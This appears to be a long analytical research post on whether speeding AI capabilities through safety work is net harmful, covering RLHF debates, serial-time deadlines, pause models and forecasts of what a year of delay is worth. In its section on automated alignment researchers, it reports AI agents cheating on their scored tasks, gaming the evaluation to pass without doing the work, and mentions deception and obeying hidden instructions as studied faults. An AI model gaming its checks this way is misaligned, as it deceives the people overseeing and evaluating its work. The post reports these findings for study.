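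AI-assisted research also matters when a laboratory keeps its advance to itself. Suppose two laboratories follow the hyperbolic curve and one is always six months ahead. When the leader has 24 months to go, it is 1.25 times as capable as its rival, and when it has one month to go, it is seven times as capable. The first system is then much more likely to decide the outcome, which affects the formula for success as well as the time taken from others.

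### Evidence from RLHF and chain-of-thought

RLHF is the best-documented case because the people who disagreed about it put numbers on their views. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI and believed that researchers needed to build the basic solution before they could study harder alignment problems. He thought it had added little to capabilities so far, because imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and other makeshift methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He also expected safety researchers in general to add little to capabilities, because there were few of them, they weren't trying to speed up progress, and extra people add less and less to a crowded field.

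A critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and should count as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because by his account a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 (it was closer to two and a half) and the only other capabilities lab to set up RLHF was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

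Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its convenient chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good the models already were. He argued that people would have found out sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT probably made the public aware only a few months early.

The two then estimated how much sooner advanced AI would arrive. The critic put total AI investment at 200 to 500 billion dollars a year, which makes 10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. For the release of ChatGPT as a whole, he guessed one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought that this money went more directly towards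 advanced AI than most AI investment does and that the race between the companies could matter a great deal.

These are guesses, but useful ones, because both men were estimating the same event and had heard each other's arguments. If an action adds 1 point to the world's success probability, its break-even value is 52 points a year if it takes one week from others, and 3.25 if it takes 16 weeks. The release was also much bigger than the research behind it. Christiano "wildly guessed" that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days.

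The effect of chain-of-thought prompting is harder to estimate. Conjecture argued that the technique's slow spread from AI Dungeon had drastically slowed progress. One respondent doubted that the idea came from there, since it is the obvious thing to try on mathematics problems and laboratories had often discussed it internally. The respondent argued that the technique caught on when models became capable enough to use it, so the delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. Conjecture pointed to accounts that traced the idea to AI Dungeon, and added that more impressive models had brought in customers and investment.

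Both accounts could be partly true, since an idea may exist for years before models are good enough to benefit from it. When we estimate the time taken from others, we should count the head start from when the technique becomes useful. If a researcher publishes it two years before then, and rivals would have thought of it within one year, she has probably taken very little time from others.

Researchers can also overestimate how easily ideas leak. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes someone's recollection of the secrecy at MIRI, where staff worried that a way of thinking would spread from them to other alignment researchers and then to OpenAI. This person thought MIRI didn't have enough evidence for the worry and should have shared more.

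The twelve-month estimate that Gan cites is a more recent figure for the gap between whole laboratories. It is a reasonable first estimate of the lead that a secret method gives its developer, though the lead will vary by method. A rival that has already run into the same obstacle may solve it within weeks, and one that chose a different approach may not look for the method at all.

### Capability gains as a share of safety work

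Many safety projects are too small for anyone to estimate their effect on dates directly. A reply to Conjecture suggests comparing the side effects of all safety research with its benefits. The reply is probably Christiano's: it puts the argument of his RLHF post into numbers, and Conjecture's answer to him elsewhere in the thread mentions another comment of his. It multiplies three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety, divided by the total number of researchers in AI. The reply guesses 1 or 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
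- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing projects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess is 10 percent.
- C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by one month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by one month. The guess is 10.

C is greater than 1 because when capabilities arrive early, governments, companies and the public lose time to prepare, as do safety researchers. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of preparation, losing a month of all ten is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research. According to the reply, C will probably rise as the wider world starts to adapt to AI.

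To see why the factors multiply, suppose A is 10 percent. If safety researchers worked on capabilities, they would speed the field up by about 10 percent. Their safety work speeds it up by a tenth of that, or 1 percent, as a side effect. Over a year, this brings capabilities forward by 0.12 months. If C is 10, the harm equals the loss of 1.2 months of safety research, or 10 percent of the twelve months the researchers produced. If A is 1 percent instead, the harm is 1 percent.

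The reply then corrects for having counted safety research as only a tenth of what makes the world safer, but capabilities research as everything that brings dangerous AI closer. More computing power, experience with products and newly trained people also bring it closer, and the reply puts the share of capabilities research below 30 percent. This would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 3 percent, and the reply settles on about 1 percent.

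Less favourable inputs change the result greatly. The first four rows below use values discussed in the reply, and the last is an illustrative combination. None of the rows includes the correction, which would multiply each result by 0.3 or less.

| Assumption | A | B | C | Harm as a share of the safety work's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition of safety work | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
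| Broad definition | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| Safety work advances capabilities as much as direct work does | 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| Ten times as much as direct work does | 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |
| Moderately pessimistic on both B and C | 10% | 50% | 20 | 100% |

People disagree most about B. According to the reply, others in the safety community seem to put it at about 100 percent, and often ten times that when they have "good alignment work" in mind. The last row is perhaps more troubling, since it reaches break-even without an extreme value for any factor.

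Two assumptions behind the estimate also favor safety work. The first is that safety research helps whoever builds the decisive system. If it helps only a laboratory with a win share of 0.20, the benefit is a fifth as large, and a harm equal to 10 percent of the benefit becomes 50 percent. The second is that the research improves safety. If only a fifth of it does, the harm rises fivefold again, to 250 percent. The reply acknowledges this problem but says that people who think the research doesn't work should argue that directly, since such research would be a waste even if it did no harm.

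B is also an average, but a laboratory is choosing one project. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that promising alignment work will have implications for capabilities, because knowing how to build an aligned general intelligence involves knowing how to build a general intelligence. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a similar objection to improving AI systems' conceptual reasoning for safety work, which is that the bottlenecks in alignment are also bottlenecks in capabilities. If these arguments are right, the most useful safety projects tend to have the highest B, so a laboratory cannot assume that its best idea has only an average B.

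Avoiding risky topics also has a downside. If a project's side effects cancel 10 percent of its value, switching to a harmless project is worthwhile only if the harmless one is at least 90 percent as useful. The reply's guess is that avoiding 30 percent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30 percent. Four times 30 percent is 120 percent, more than the field's whole output, so at least the top of that range is too high. The loss could still plausibly exceed 30 percent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

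### Time lost now and regained later

All of this assumes that a month is equally valuable whenever it comes. Christiano drops that assumption in his argument about overhangs, which he illustrated with figures in his reply to Conjecture. Suppose some work makes AI look a year more advanced today than it otherwise would. He thinks dangerous AI might then arrive only half a year early, because it also takes time to grow investment, produce chips, train people and build products. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the gain offsets the loss.

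In general, let the world lose L years now, each worth v₁ points of success probability, and regain R years later, each worth v₂. The change in success probability is

ΔS = Rv₂ − Lv₁

The acceleration does no net harm if v₂/v₁ is at least L/R. Later years must be worth at least twice as much as present ones if half the lost time comes back, four times as much if a quarter comes back, and ten times as much if a tenth does.

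Looking only at when dangerous AI arrives would miss this. In Christiano's example, the arrival date moves by half a year. If a year is worth 1 point now and 2 points later, that half-year is a loss of half a point at today's value or 1 point at the later value, but the full calculation gives a loss of zero.

The argument needs later time to be worth more, which Christiano expects because people will invest more in safety, and do better research, as the danger gets closer. It also needs some of the lost time to come back, and there are several ways this could fail:

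- The overhang may be the only thing that keeps dangerous AI from arriving. Closing it then brings the danger forward, and there is no later time to regain.
- Better models may attract investment, or give researchers longer to learn from them. The later slowdown then shrinks or disappears.
- The overhang might not have closed by itself before dangerous AI arrived, in which case the action uses up time that the world would have kept.

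One reader described a case in which speeding up research takes no time from others. Suppose you know for certain that advanced AI is X years away, and a button makes half of the remaining research happen at once. Progress then stops for X/2 years and resumes exactly as before. Advanced AI still arrives in X years, but the world has X/2 years to study more capable models. The example is useful mainly for showing how many conditions must hold. The reader concluded that anyone unsure of them should leave the overhang alone.

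There is a little evidence on whether lost time is later regained. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies. Large advances seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If AI follows this pattern, the field stays ahead of where it would have been, and none of the lost time is regained. The data set was small, the analysis was not rigorous, and the technologies it covered were not slowing down. The commenter still thought Christiano was probably right.

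AI-assisted research would probably weaken the overhang argument too. Christiano's half-year comes back because people and products take time to catch up with better models. If AI systems do more of the catching up themselves, better models also speed it up, and less time comes back.

Christiano and Conjecture disagreed less than their dispute suggests. Christiano thought faster progress had probably gone from good to bad on balance around the time of GPT-3, while Conjecture put the change at about GPT-2, the model before. Christiano said he might change his mind if it turned out that good safety work could not begin until researchers had systems that actually showed the dangers.

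## When extra time lowers the risk

Extra time lowers the risk when what people learn during it outweighs the added exposure to models already in use. Researchers might finish work that the safety of the decisive system depends on, or build up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Both the learning and the exposure can change a lot from year to year.

### A deadline for serial work

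Nate Soares illustrated his 2022 argument about serial time with a toy model in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take one person five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. Researchers can work on all four at once, so the serial work takes 25 years in total.

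The 900 person-years divide into 180 pieces of five years each. With 180 productive researchers they take five years, and with 36 they take 25. Soares's more realistic version has 1,800 people, a tenth of whom do the job correctly half the time, which is equivalent to 90 productive researchers finishing in ten years. Once the field has 36 productive people, hiring more does not produce the solution any sooner, because the serial pieces will still take until year 25.

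Now suppose dangerous AI is 26 years away, one year more than the serial work needs. An action that brings AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, so alignment would not be solved in time, even if the same action immediately completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. A laboratory that compared only the amounts of research would still go ahead, because it would see nine tenths of the problem solved in exchange for two years.

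### When nobody knows the date

If the date AI arrives is fixed, losing two years either determines whether the field finishes in time or makes no difference. The field could lose them and still finish if AI were 30 years away, and would fail even if it kept them if AI were 20 years away. Nobody knows the date, so a useful model needs a range of dates.

Let T be the number of years until dangerous AI would arrive, and N the number of years that the serial work needs. If nothing else can go wrong, the success probability is the chance that T is greater than N. An action that takes t years from everyone reduces this to the chance that T is greater than N + t. The loss is the chance that T falls between the two:

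loss = P(N < T ≤ N + t) ≈ t × f(N)

Here f(N) is the chance per year that dangerous AI arrives around the critical date. If that chance is 3 percent a year around year 25, losing two years costs about 6 points, and the value of a year is 3 points. (The 3 percent is illustrative. A bell curve centred on year 26 with a standard deviation of 13 years gives roughly that figure.)

A research programme with a break-even value of 2 points a year would then do harm, because it gains the world 1 point but loses 1.5 by taking half a year from everyone. If it takes only 0.6 months, as estimated from a 5 percent speedup, it loses 0.15 points and is well worth doing.

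In this model, the value of an extra year depends on how likely AI is to arrive around the date the work would be finished, not on how soon people expect it. Lost time therefore does the most harm when the two dates are likely to be close. If the work would take about 25 years, someone who is nearly sure that AI will arrive within ten, and gives each year around year 25 only a 0.5 percent chance, should value an extra year at half a percentage point. That person may be far more frightened than someone who values a year at 3 points.

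The serial requirement is also uncertain. If N could be anywhere from 10 to 40 years, we average f(N) over that range. If there is an even chance that alignment needs no long serial work, the value of a year falls from 3 points to 1.5, which is below the programme's break-even value. The decision therefore depends largely on whether Soares is right about the kind of research alignment needs.

### How much of alignment is serial

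Soares expects the serial part to be theoretical. He compares it to general relativity, where one person had to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. Some fields also have to wait for a new generation who learn the flawed framework well enough to use it and are young enough to replace it. He argues that if alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join. He considers studying how an artificial mind behaves the most parallel work, since thousands of people with good tools could do it at once. When work might advance capabilities, he is therefore more favourable to it if it is theoretical than if it is empirical, though he still wants researchers to avoid publishing large advances.

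One reader objected that all of these examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial, and that engineering is much easier to divide up, as the pace of technology in wartime suggests. Someone replied that this was true, but that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody invents the framework, many engineers can help build on it.

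Another reader doubted that the framework is necessary. Developers might manage with a craft of alignment, meaning methods that work on current systems without a general theory behind them, and use each aligned system to help align the next. They would then face a series of short deadlines instead of one 25 years away, and the craft would have to stay ahead of capabilities at each one. Lost time would still matter, but how much would depend on how close behind capabilities were.

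Another argument is that researchers need capable models to study, which Christiano mentioned as something that might change his mind about the value of speed. An example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, supports a weaker claim, that some serial work may be impossible until the right kind of system exists. People can make little sense of the features that a small network learns from handwritten digits, but they can understand many of the features that a larger network learns from photographs.

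If so, the time that counts runs from the arrival of suitable models to the arrival of dangerous AI. For example, if suitable models are 10 years away and dangerous AI is 26 years away, the field has 16 years for this work. Bringing both dates forward by two years doesn't change this, but bringing only dangerous AI forward by two years leaves 14.

Soares replies that the interval will be short. By the time models are capable enough, several groups will be making the same discoveries, much of the important knowledge will be public or easy to steal, and some people will be too excited to stop. There may be many researchers by then, but they will have only a few calendar years to work.

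A commenter who agreed that this interval matters guessed that each doubling of it is worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. Extending it from four years to five is about a third of a doubling, so the extra year would be worth 0.16 to 0.32 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the 3 points in the example above. Another commenter thought the interval would probably be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood how it worked.

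Finally, the 25 years are measured at the speed of human thought, and AI systems may think faster. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and in the last three years AI systems do serial research six times as fast as people. The field then gets 7 years of serial work from people and the equivalent of 18 from AI, which adds up to the 25 it needs. Losing one of the first seven years would leave it one year short, while losing one of the last three would leave it six years short. Faster research therefore also makes the later years more valuable.

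But the same systems can work on capabilities. If they speed up that work sixfold too, the last three years shrink to six months, and the AI systems can do only three years' worth of serial alignment work instead of 18. The field ends up with 10 years' worth in total, the same as without automation. Automation helps with the deadline only if it speeds up alignment more than capabilities.

### What automated researchers have done so far

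Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial that gives some idea of how fast automated alignment research can go. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's language models, had to train a strong model with a much weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Scores ran from 0, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it possibly could.

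Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared the results on a forum. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour a copy worked.

The best method carried over fairly well to tasks the copies had not seen, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with its normal training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, so the result may be weak evidence about the approach. Some copies also cheated. On the mathematics task, for example, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so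 it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the idea to ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and get a score from a separate evaluator. The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, largely without making the models less capable, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

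Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts and so probably includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs.

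Soares would call this parallel work. The 800 hours in the April trial come to about 90 hours for each copy, and both experiments consisted of many short attempts at a problem with a clear score. Neither tested whether AI systems can do the conceptual work that he expects to take decades. If agents can do the parallel part cheaply, his warning gets stronger, because a laboratory that sacrifices serial time to get more parallel work done would be giving it up for something that will soon cost $22 an hour.

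In its summary of the August experiment, Anthropic presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. But in its account of the April trial, the company says that alignment research often involves vaguer problems than capabilities research does. Vague problems are harder to automate because nobody can score the answers reliably.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI systems doing it aren't trying to deceive anyone. They might produce convincing research with critical errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then believe that the next system was safe when it wasn't. Time spent on such research would make them more confident without making success more likely, and it could do further harm if that confidence led them to release the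 system earlier.

### State risk and step risk

Soares's model has a single deadline, and waiting does no harm until then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adds the danger from models already in use. Gan considers one laboratory from the time AI fully automates software engineering to the time it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and capability, F, rises from 0 to 1.

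Gan distinguishes two kinds of risk, following Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State risk* builds up with each month spent at a capability level, because a model that stays in use has more chances to do something disastrous. *Step risk* comes with each advance to a higher level, because nobody knows how a stronger model will behave until somebody has trained it. If a laboratory halves its speed, it spends twice as long at each level and takes on twice the state risk, but the step risk is unchanged because the laboratory still makes the same advances.

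Let h(F) be the state hazard per month at capability F, k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability, and F′ the speed at which capability rises. Before we allow for safety research, the hazard per month is h(F) + k(F)F′. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of danger in the same proportion:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′] × e^(−S)

A stock of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory normally spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. This adds 0.086 to the stock each month, so a month of research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H.

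We can now see when time does not become safety. If research produces no knowledge, S stays at zero, and the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) × (dt/dF) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The second term is the same at any speed, but the first grows with dt/dF, the time spent per unit of capability, so going slower only adds danger. In one of Gan's examples, the laboratory cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of its computing power, so work that would have taken 18 months takes 30. If safety research has no effect, this raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

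A limit on the monthly hazard can raise the total risk for a similar reason. Suppose research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, and the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. A laboratory that slows down enough to stay under his limit falls 52 months behind. Each month is less dangerous, but there are so many more of them that the probability of catastrophe rises by 20.1 percentage points.

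### The value of one month's pause

Suppose the laboratory stops capability research for a short time, keeps its safety research going, and then continues exactly as it would have done. Three quantities decide whether this helps:

- A is the cumulative hazard still to come, from both state and step risk.
- w is the state hazard per month of the current model, h(F)e^(−S).
- m is the safety knowledge gained in a month.

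A month's pause adds w of exposure. The knowledge gained during it removes a fraction m of everything that comes later, which saves mA. The net saving, v, is therefore

v = mA − w

At the start of the period A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The first model is nearly harmless, with w at 0.00235 a month. The saving starts at 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117 a month. A full month of pause saves slightly less, about 0.112, because there is less hazard left to remove as the pause goes on. That lowers the cumulative hazard to 1.274 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

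Nobody has measured m. Gan chose it so that a twelve-month pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, both figures from the AI Futures Project. The project's 40 percent figure was for a system of outside risk assessment, and Gan says applying it to this kind of pause is a modelling assumption. In his paper on dividing computing power, Gan tries other judgements about what the pause would achieve, which give values of m from about 0.06 to 0.12. With those values, the first month would save between 0.08 and 0.16.

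The saving shrinks as capability rises. The figures below follow from Gan's equations, with the usual amount of safety research during the pause.

| Month when the pause starts | Capability | Hazard still to come (A) | Saved by learning (mA) | Added by waiting (w) | Net saving (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
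| 12 | 0.29 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

After month 15.9, extra time raises the risk instead of lowering it. By then the hazard still to come has fallen by about a third, but the hazard of standing still has grown to 35 times its starting level, so most of the change comes from the danger of the current model. This reversal happens late because capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, and three quarters of the full-speed hazard lies in that half.

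A negative value at month 16 means that stopping then, next to a dangerous model, is worse than going on. It does not justify having hurried to get there, because the laboratory would have done better to stop a year earlier.

The benefit of pausing also depends on how the developer uses its computing power during the pause. If it moves the computing power from capability research into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. The first month then saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

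### Which assumptions matter most

Within the model, the finding that an early pause helps is fairly robust. The first month is worthwhile as long as m is greater than w/A, or 0.0017. This is about 2 percent of the rate Gan assumes, so even very weak research would be enough. But the result depends on the first model being nearly harmless. If its hazard were about fifty times as high, with the total unchanged, the first month would have no net benefit.

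The date when pausing stops helping is less certain. Gan assumes that half of the danger at full speed is state risk. If all of it were step risk, standing still would be safe, and a pause would help at any date as long as researchers learned something. If all of it were state risk, w would double, and at the same rate of learning the date would move to about month 14.8. If researchers learned a quarter as fast and the full-speed danger stayed the same, the date would move to about month 13.2, and the first month would lower the risk by only 0.027.

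Gan also assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that early knowledge fully protects later models. Both assumptions are doubtful, given the argument that researchers need capable models to study. He tests them with a twelve-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research. In the basic scenario, starting the pause at once is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting at once is still best if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of all knowledge goes out of date along the way, the best time to start is month 2.1, but the laboratory gains only 0.03 points by waiting until then.

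Waiting makes a real difference only when both happen. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 if it starts at once. If the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start is month 26.1, and the advantage over starting at once grows from 3.1 to 6.2 points. Bostrom (2026), considering the timing from the standpoint of people alive today, often favours a similar approach of moving quickly to advanced capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

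The calculations so far have held computing power constant during a pause. If chips keep arriving, the laboratory resumes with more of them and passes through the dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, this makes an early pause useful even if nobody learns anything. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard but avoids 0.201 later, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than it later avoids.

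This is the overhang from Christiano's argument, except that here the sudden catch-up is a benefit. That holds only because Gan assumes step risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. If a rushed advance is more dangerous than a gradual one, the catch-up could cancel or reverse the gain.

The last important assumption is that the danger ends when AI passes the top human experts, perhaps because a system that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late can still help reduce it. Gan compares the two cases for a rule that makes researchers work with older AI models. The rule puts most of a year's delay near the end of the period, and it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6.8 points if the danger ends there and by 29.8 points if state risk continues afterwards. Someone who expects the danger to continue therefore has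 reason to value late months much more.

### Waiting while other dangers continue

Wars and engineered diseases could also destroy humanity while it waits, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent them. Damon Binder built a simple model of this in 2021, and Gan identifies its condition for waiting as the same one that he uses. Humanity can build a superintelligence whenever it chooses. Let r be the yearly rate of extinction from everything else, and p(t) the probability that a system built in year t is aligned. An aligned system ends all the other dangers, and a misaligned one kills everybody. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until year t, multiplied by the chance that the system is aligned:

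W(t) = e^(−rt) × p(t)

If p is the developer's chance of solving alignment after t years, the chance that humanity survives until then and the developer succeeds is e^(−rt) × p. This changes at a rate of e^(−rt) × (p′ − rp), where p′ is the yearly improvement in p. Waiting helps as long as p′/p, the proportional improvement in safety, is greater than r, the background rate of extinction.

Suppose the risk of misalignment, q = 1 − p, falls at a rate g each year. Then p′ = gq, and the best time to build comes when gq = r(1 − q), which gives

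q = r / (r + g)

With Binder's inputs of 10 percent a year for g and 0.1 percent for r, humanity should wait until the risk of misalignment falls to about 1 percent. When the risk is still 40 percent, another year adds about 4 points through better alignment and subtracts 0.06 points through other dangers. When the risk is 5 percent, another year adds 0.5 points and subtracts 0.1.

In both models, the value of waiting another year is what people learn in that year minus the danger they are exposed to. The background danger in Binder's model stays constant, so waiting stops being worthwhile when little is left to learn. In Gan's model, the danger comes from AI itself and rises steeply, so a pause can stop being worthwhile while people still have much to learn.

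The success probability covers only misalignment, so these other dangers have to be subtracted separately from the value of an extra year. At a background rate of 0.1 percent, the correction is less than 0.1 points a year, too small to change most decisions. At 1 percent, it could be almost a full point, enough to matter to a laboratory with a break-even value of 2. If the background rate never falls, humanity should eventually build the system however dangerous it is, because waiting forever would mean certain extinction.

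Binder also considers actors who care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk at 1 percent. It would then be willing to build at a misalignment risk of about 9 percent, even though humanity as a whole should wait until that risk falls to 1 percent. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk if it lowers misalignment risk enough for such a government to build, but not enough for building to be best for everyone.

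If the government is the only actor, publishing the technique doesn't necessarily do harm, even if it leads the government to build sooner. Suppose the technique cuts the risk from 15 to 8 percent, and the government builds at once. Without it, the government would have waited about five years for the risk to fall to 9 percent, then built the system anyway. Publishing does harm only if something better would have happened during those five years, such as the adoption of a common rule or a more careful actor building the system first.

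## Published estimates of what a year is worth

Someone who says that a year of delay is worth 1 percent may be predicting that one more year would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Whether it would depends on what researchers and governments would do with the time. Or they may mean that they would accept 1 more percentage point of risk to have advanced AI a year sooner. That depends on how much they mind people dying while waiting for better medicine, and on whether they count people who have not been born.

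The value of a year, v, is the predicted number of points of success probability that an extra year adds. The tolerance, c, is the largest number of points a person would give up to get advanced AI one year earlier. An extra year is worth having if v is greater than c. An action that takes t years from everyone loses tv points, but it also brings the benefits of AI forward, which is worth tc points. We should compare the break-even value with v − c, the net loss per year.

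People who agree about the risk can still reach opposite decisions about the research programme with a break-even value of 2 points a year. Suppose they all accept that v is 2.5 (an illustrative figure). Someone who deducts 0.01 for waiting gets 2.49, which is more than 2, and would reject the programme. Someone who deducts 1 gets 1.5 and would accept it, because that is less than 2.

### How much risk a year removes

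Eli Lifland's *Forecasting thread* (2022) asked people how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) arrived in various periods. Lifland's own answers were 60 percent for 2025 to 2030, 55 percent for the 2030s, 50 percent for 2040 to 2060, and 45 percent after that. Measured between the midpoints of the periods, the risk falls by 5 percentage points in the first 7.5 years and by another 5 in the next 15, so each year of delay is worth about 0.67 points at first and 0.33 later.

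Lifland thought the overall chance of success was about 50 percent. Ten of those 50 points come from cases where alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. Another 20 come from cases that take hard technical work, with a lot of help from weaker AIs, and he guessed that time matters most here. The last 20 come from cases that need both technical work and a coordinated slowdown. He wasn't sure that later dates help in those cases, because the leading developers might by then care less about alignment.

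Other forecasters' estimates in the thread differed by more than a factor of ten. Kokotajlo's answers for the first three of these periods were 90, 75 and 50 percent, which make a year worth 2 points and then 1.7. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, answered 53, 41 and 30 percent, which make it worth 1.6 points and then 0.7. Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered 12, 11 and 8 percent, which make it worth 0.13 points and then 0.2. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, since someone who puts the total risk at 12 percent can't expect each of the next 15 years to remove a point.

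These forecasts may also overstate what a laboratory achieves by holding back a paper. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, that is probably because it was hard to build, and progress near the end may then be slow enough for people to keep up. A laboratory that holds back a paper gains time but doesn't make AGI harder to build, so it doesn't get the slower progress that usually comes with a late date.

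McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated the effect of delay directly. He began with the existential risk from a superintelligence built that year. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10 percent, but his estimate allowed for a lot of future safety work. McAleese thought the risk could be 90 percent or more with no safety work at all. He settled on 50 percent and assumed that each year of research would remove 1 percentage point, so solving alignment would take about 50 years.

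McAleese used a straight line because he guessed that opposing effects cancel. Progress slows because researchers do the easy work first, but it speeds up as more researchers join each year and as their work becomes more relevant, because the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones. One reader was very sceptical that going from 50 to 49 percent would take about as long as going from 2 to 1 unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese conceded that he might have underestimated diminishing returns.

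The shape of the decline in risk matters more for later years than for the first. If each year removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, the first year would still be worth 1 point, but a year would be worth only 0.2 points once the risk had fallen to 10 percent. After 50 years, the risk would be 18 percent instead of zero. McAleese's 1 point a year and his 50 years are the same guess written in two ways, so neither supports the other.

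The largest estimates are for time at a particular moment. Katja Grace argued in *Winning the power to lose* (2025) that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down are mostly on the same side, because they will all share the outcome. Matthew Barnett, who leans towards speeding up, commented that AI has about a 4 percent chance of directly causing human extinction within 30 years. He doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce that risk, because he thinks safety research depends on seeing how the technology behaves in wide use.

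Greenblatt replied that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by around a half or maybe a third. He meant a pause that begins when AI systems can do all the work relevant to safety, and that stops only the growth of general capability. People would keep using existing systems, which partly answers Barnett's objection. If the risk starts at 40 percent, close to Greenblatt's 2022 figure for the 2030s, such a pause removes 13 to 20 percentage points, or about 7 to 10 a year. That is several times what his forecasts imply for an ordinary year.

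The AI Futures Project's pacing example has the largest numbers, a 75 percent risk at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime of safety cases. A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or release, and outside assessors examine it. The 35-point difference is the effect of the whole regime, so the value of a year depends on how long the regime would delay AI. A one-year delay would make it 35 points a year, and a five-year delay would make it 7. Some of the benefit would also come without any delay, because assessors can make a developer fix a fault. Gan built the same 35 points into his model, so his result isn't an independent estimate.

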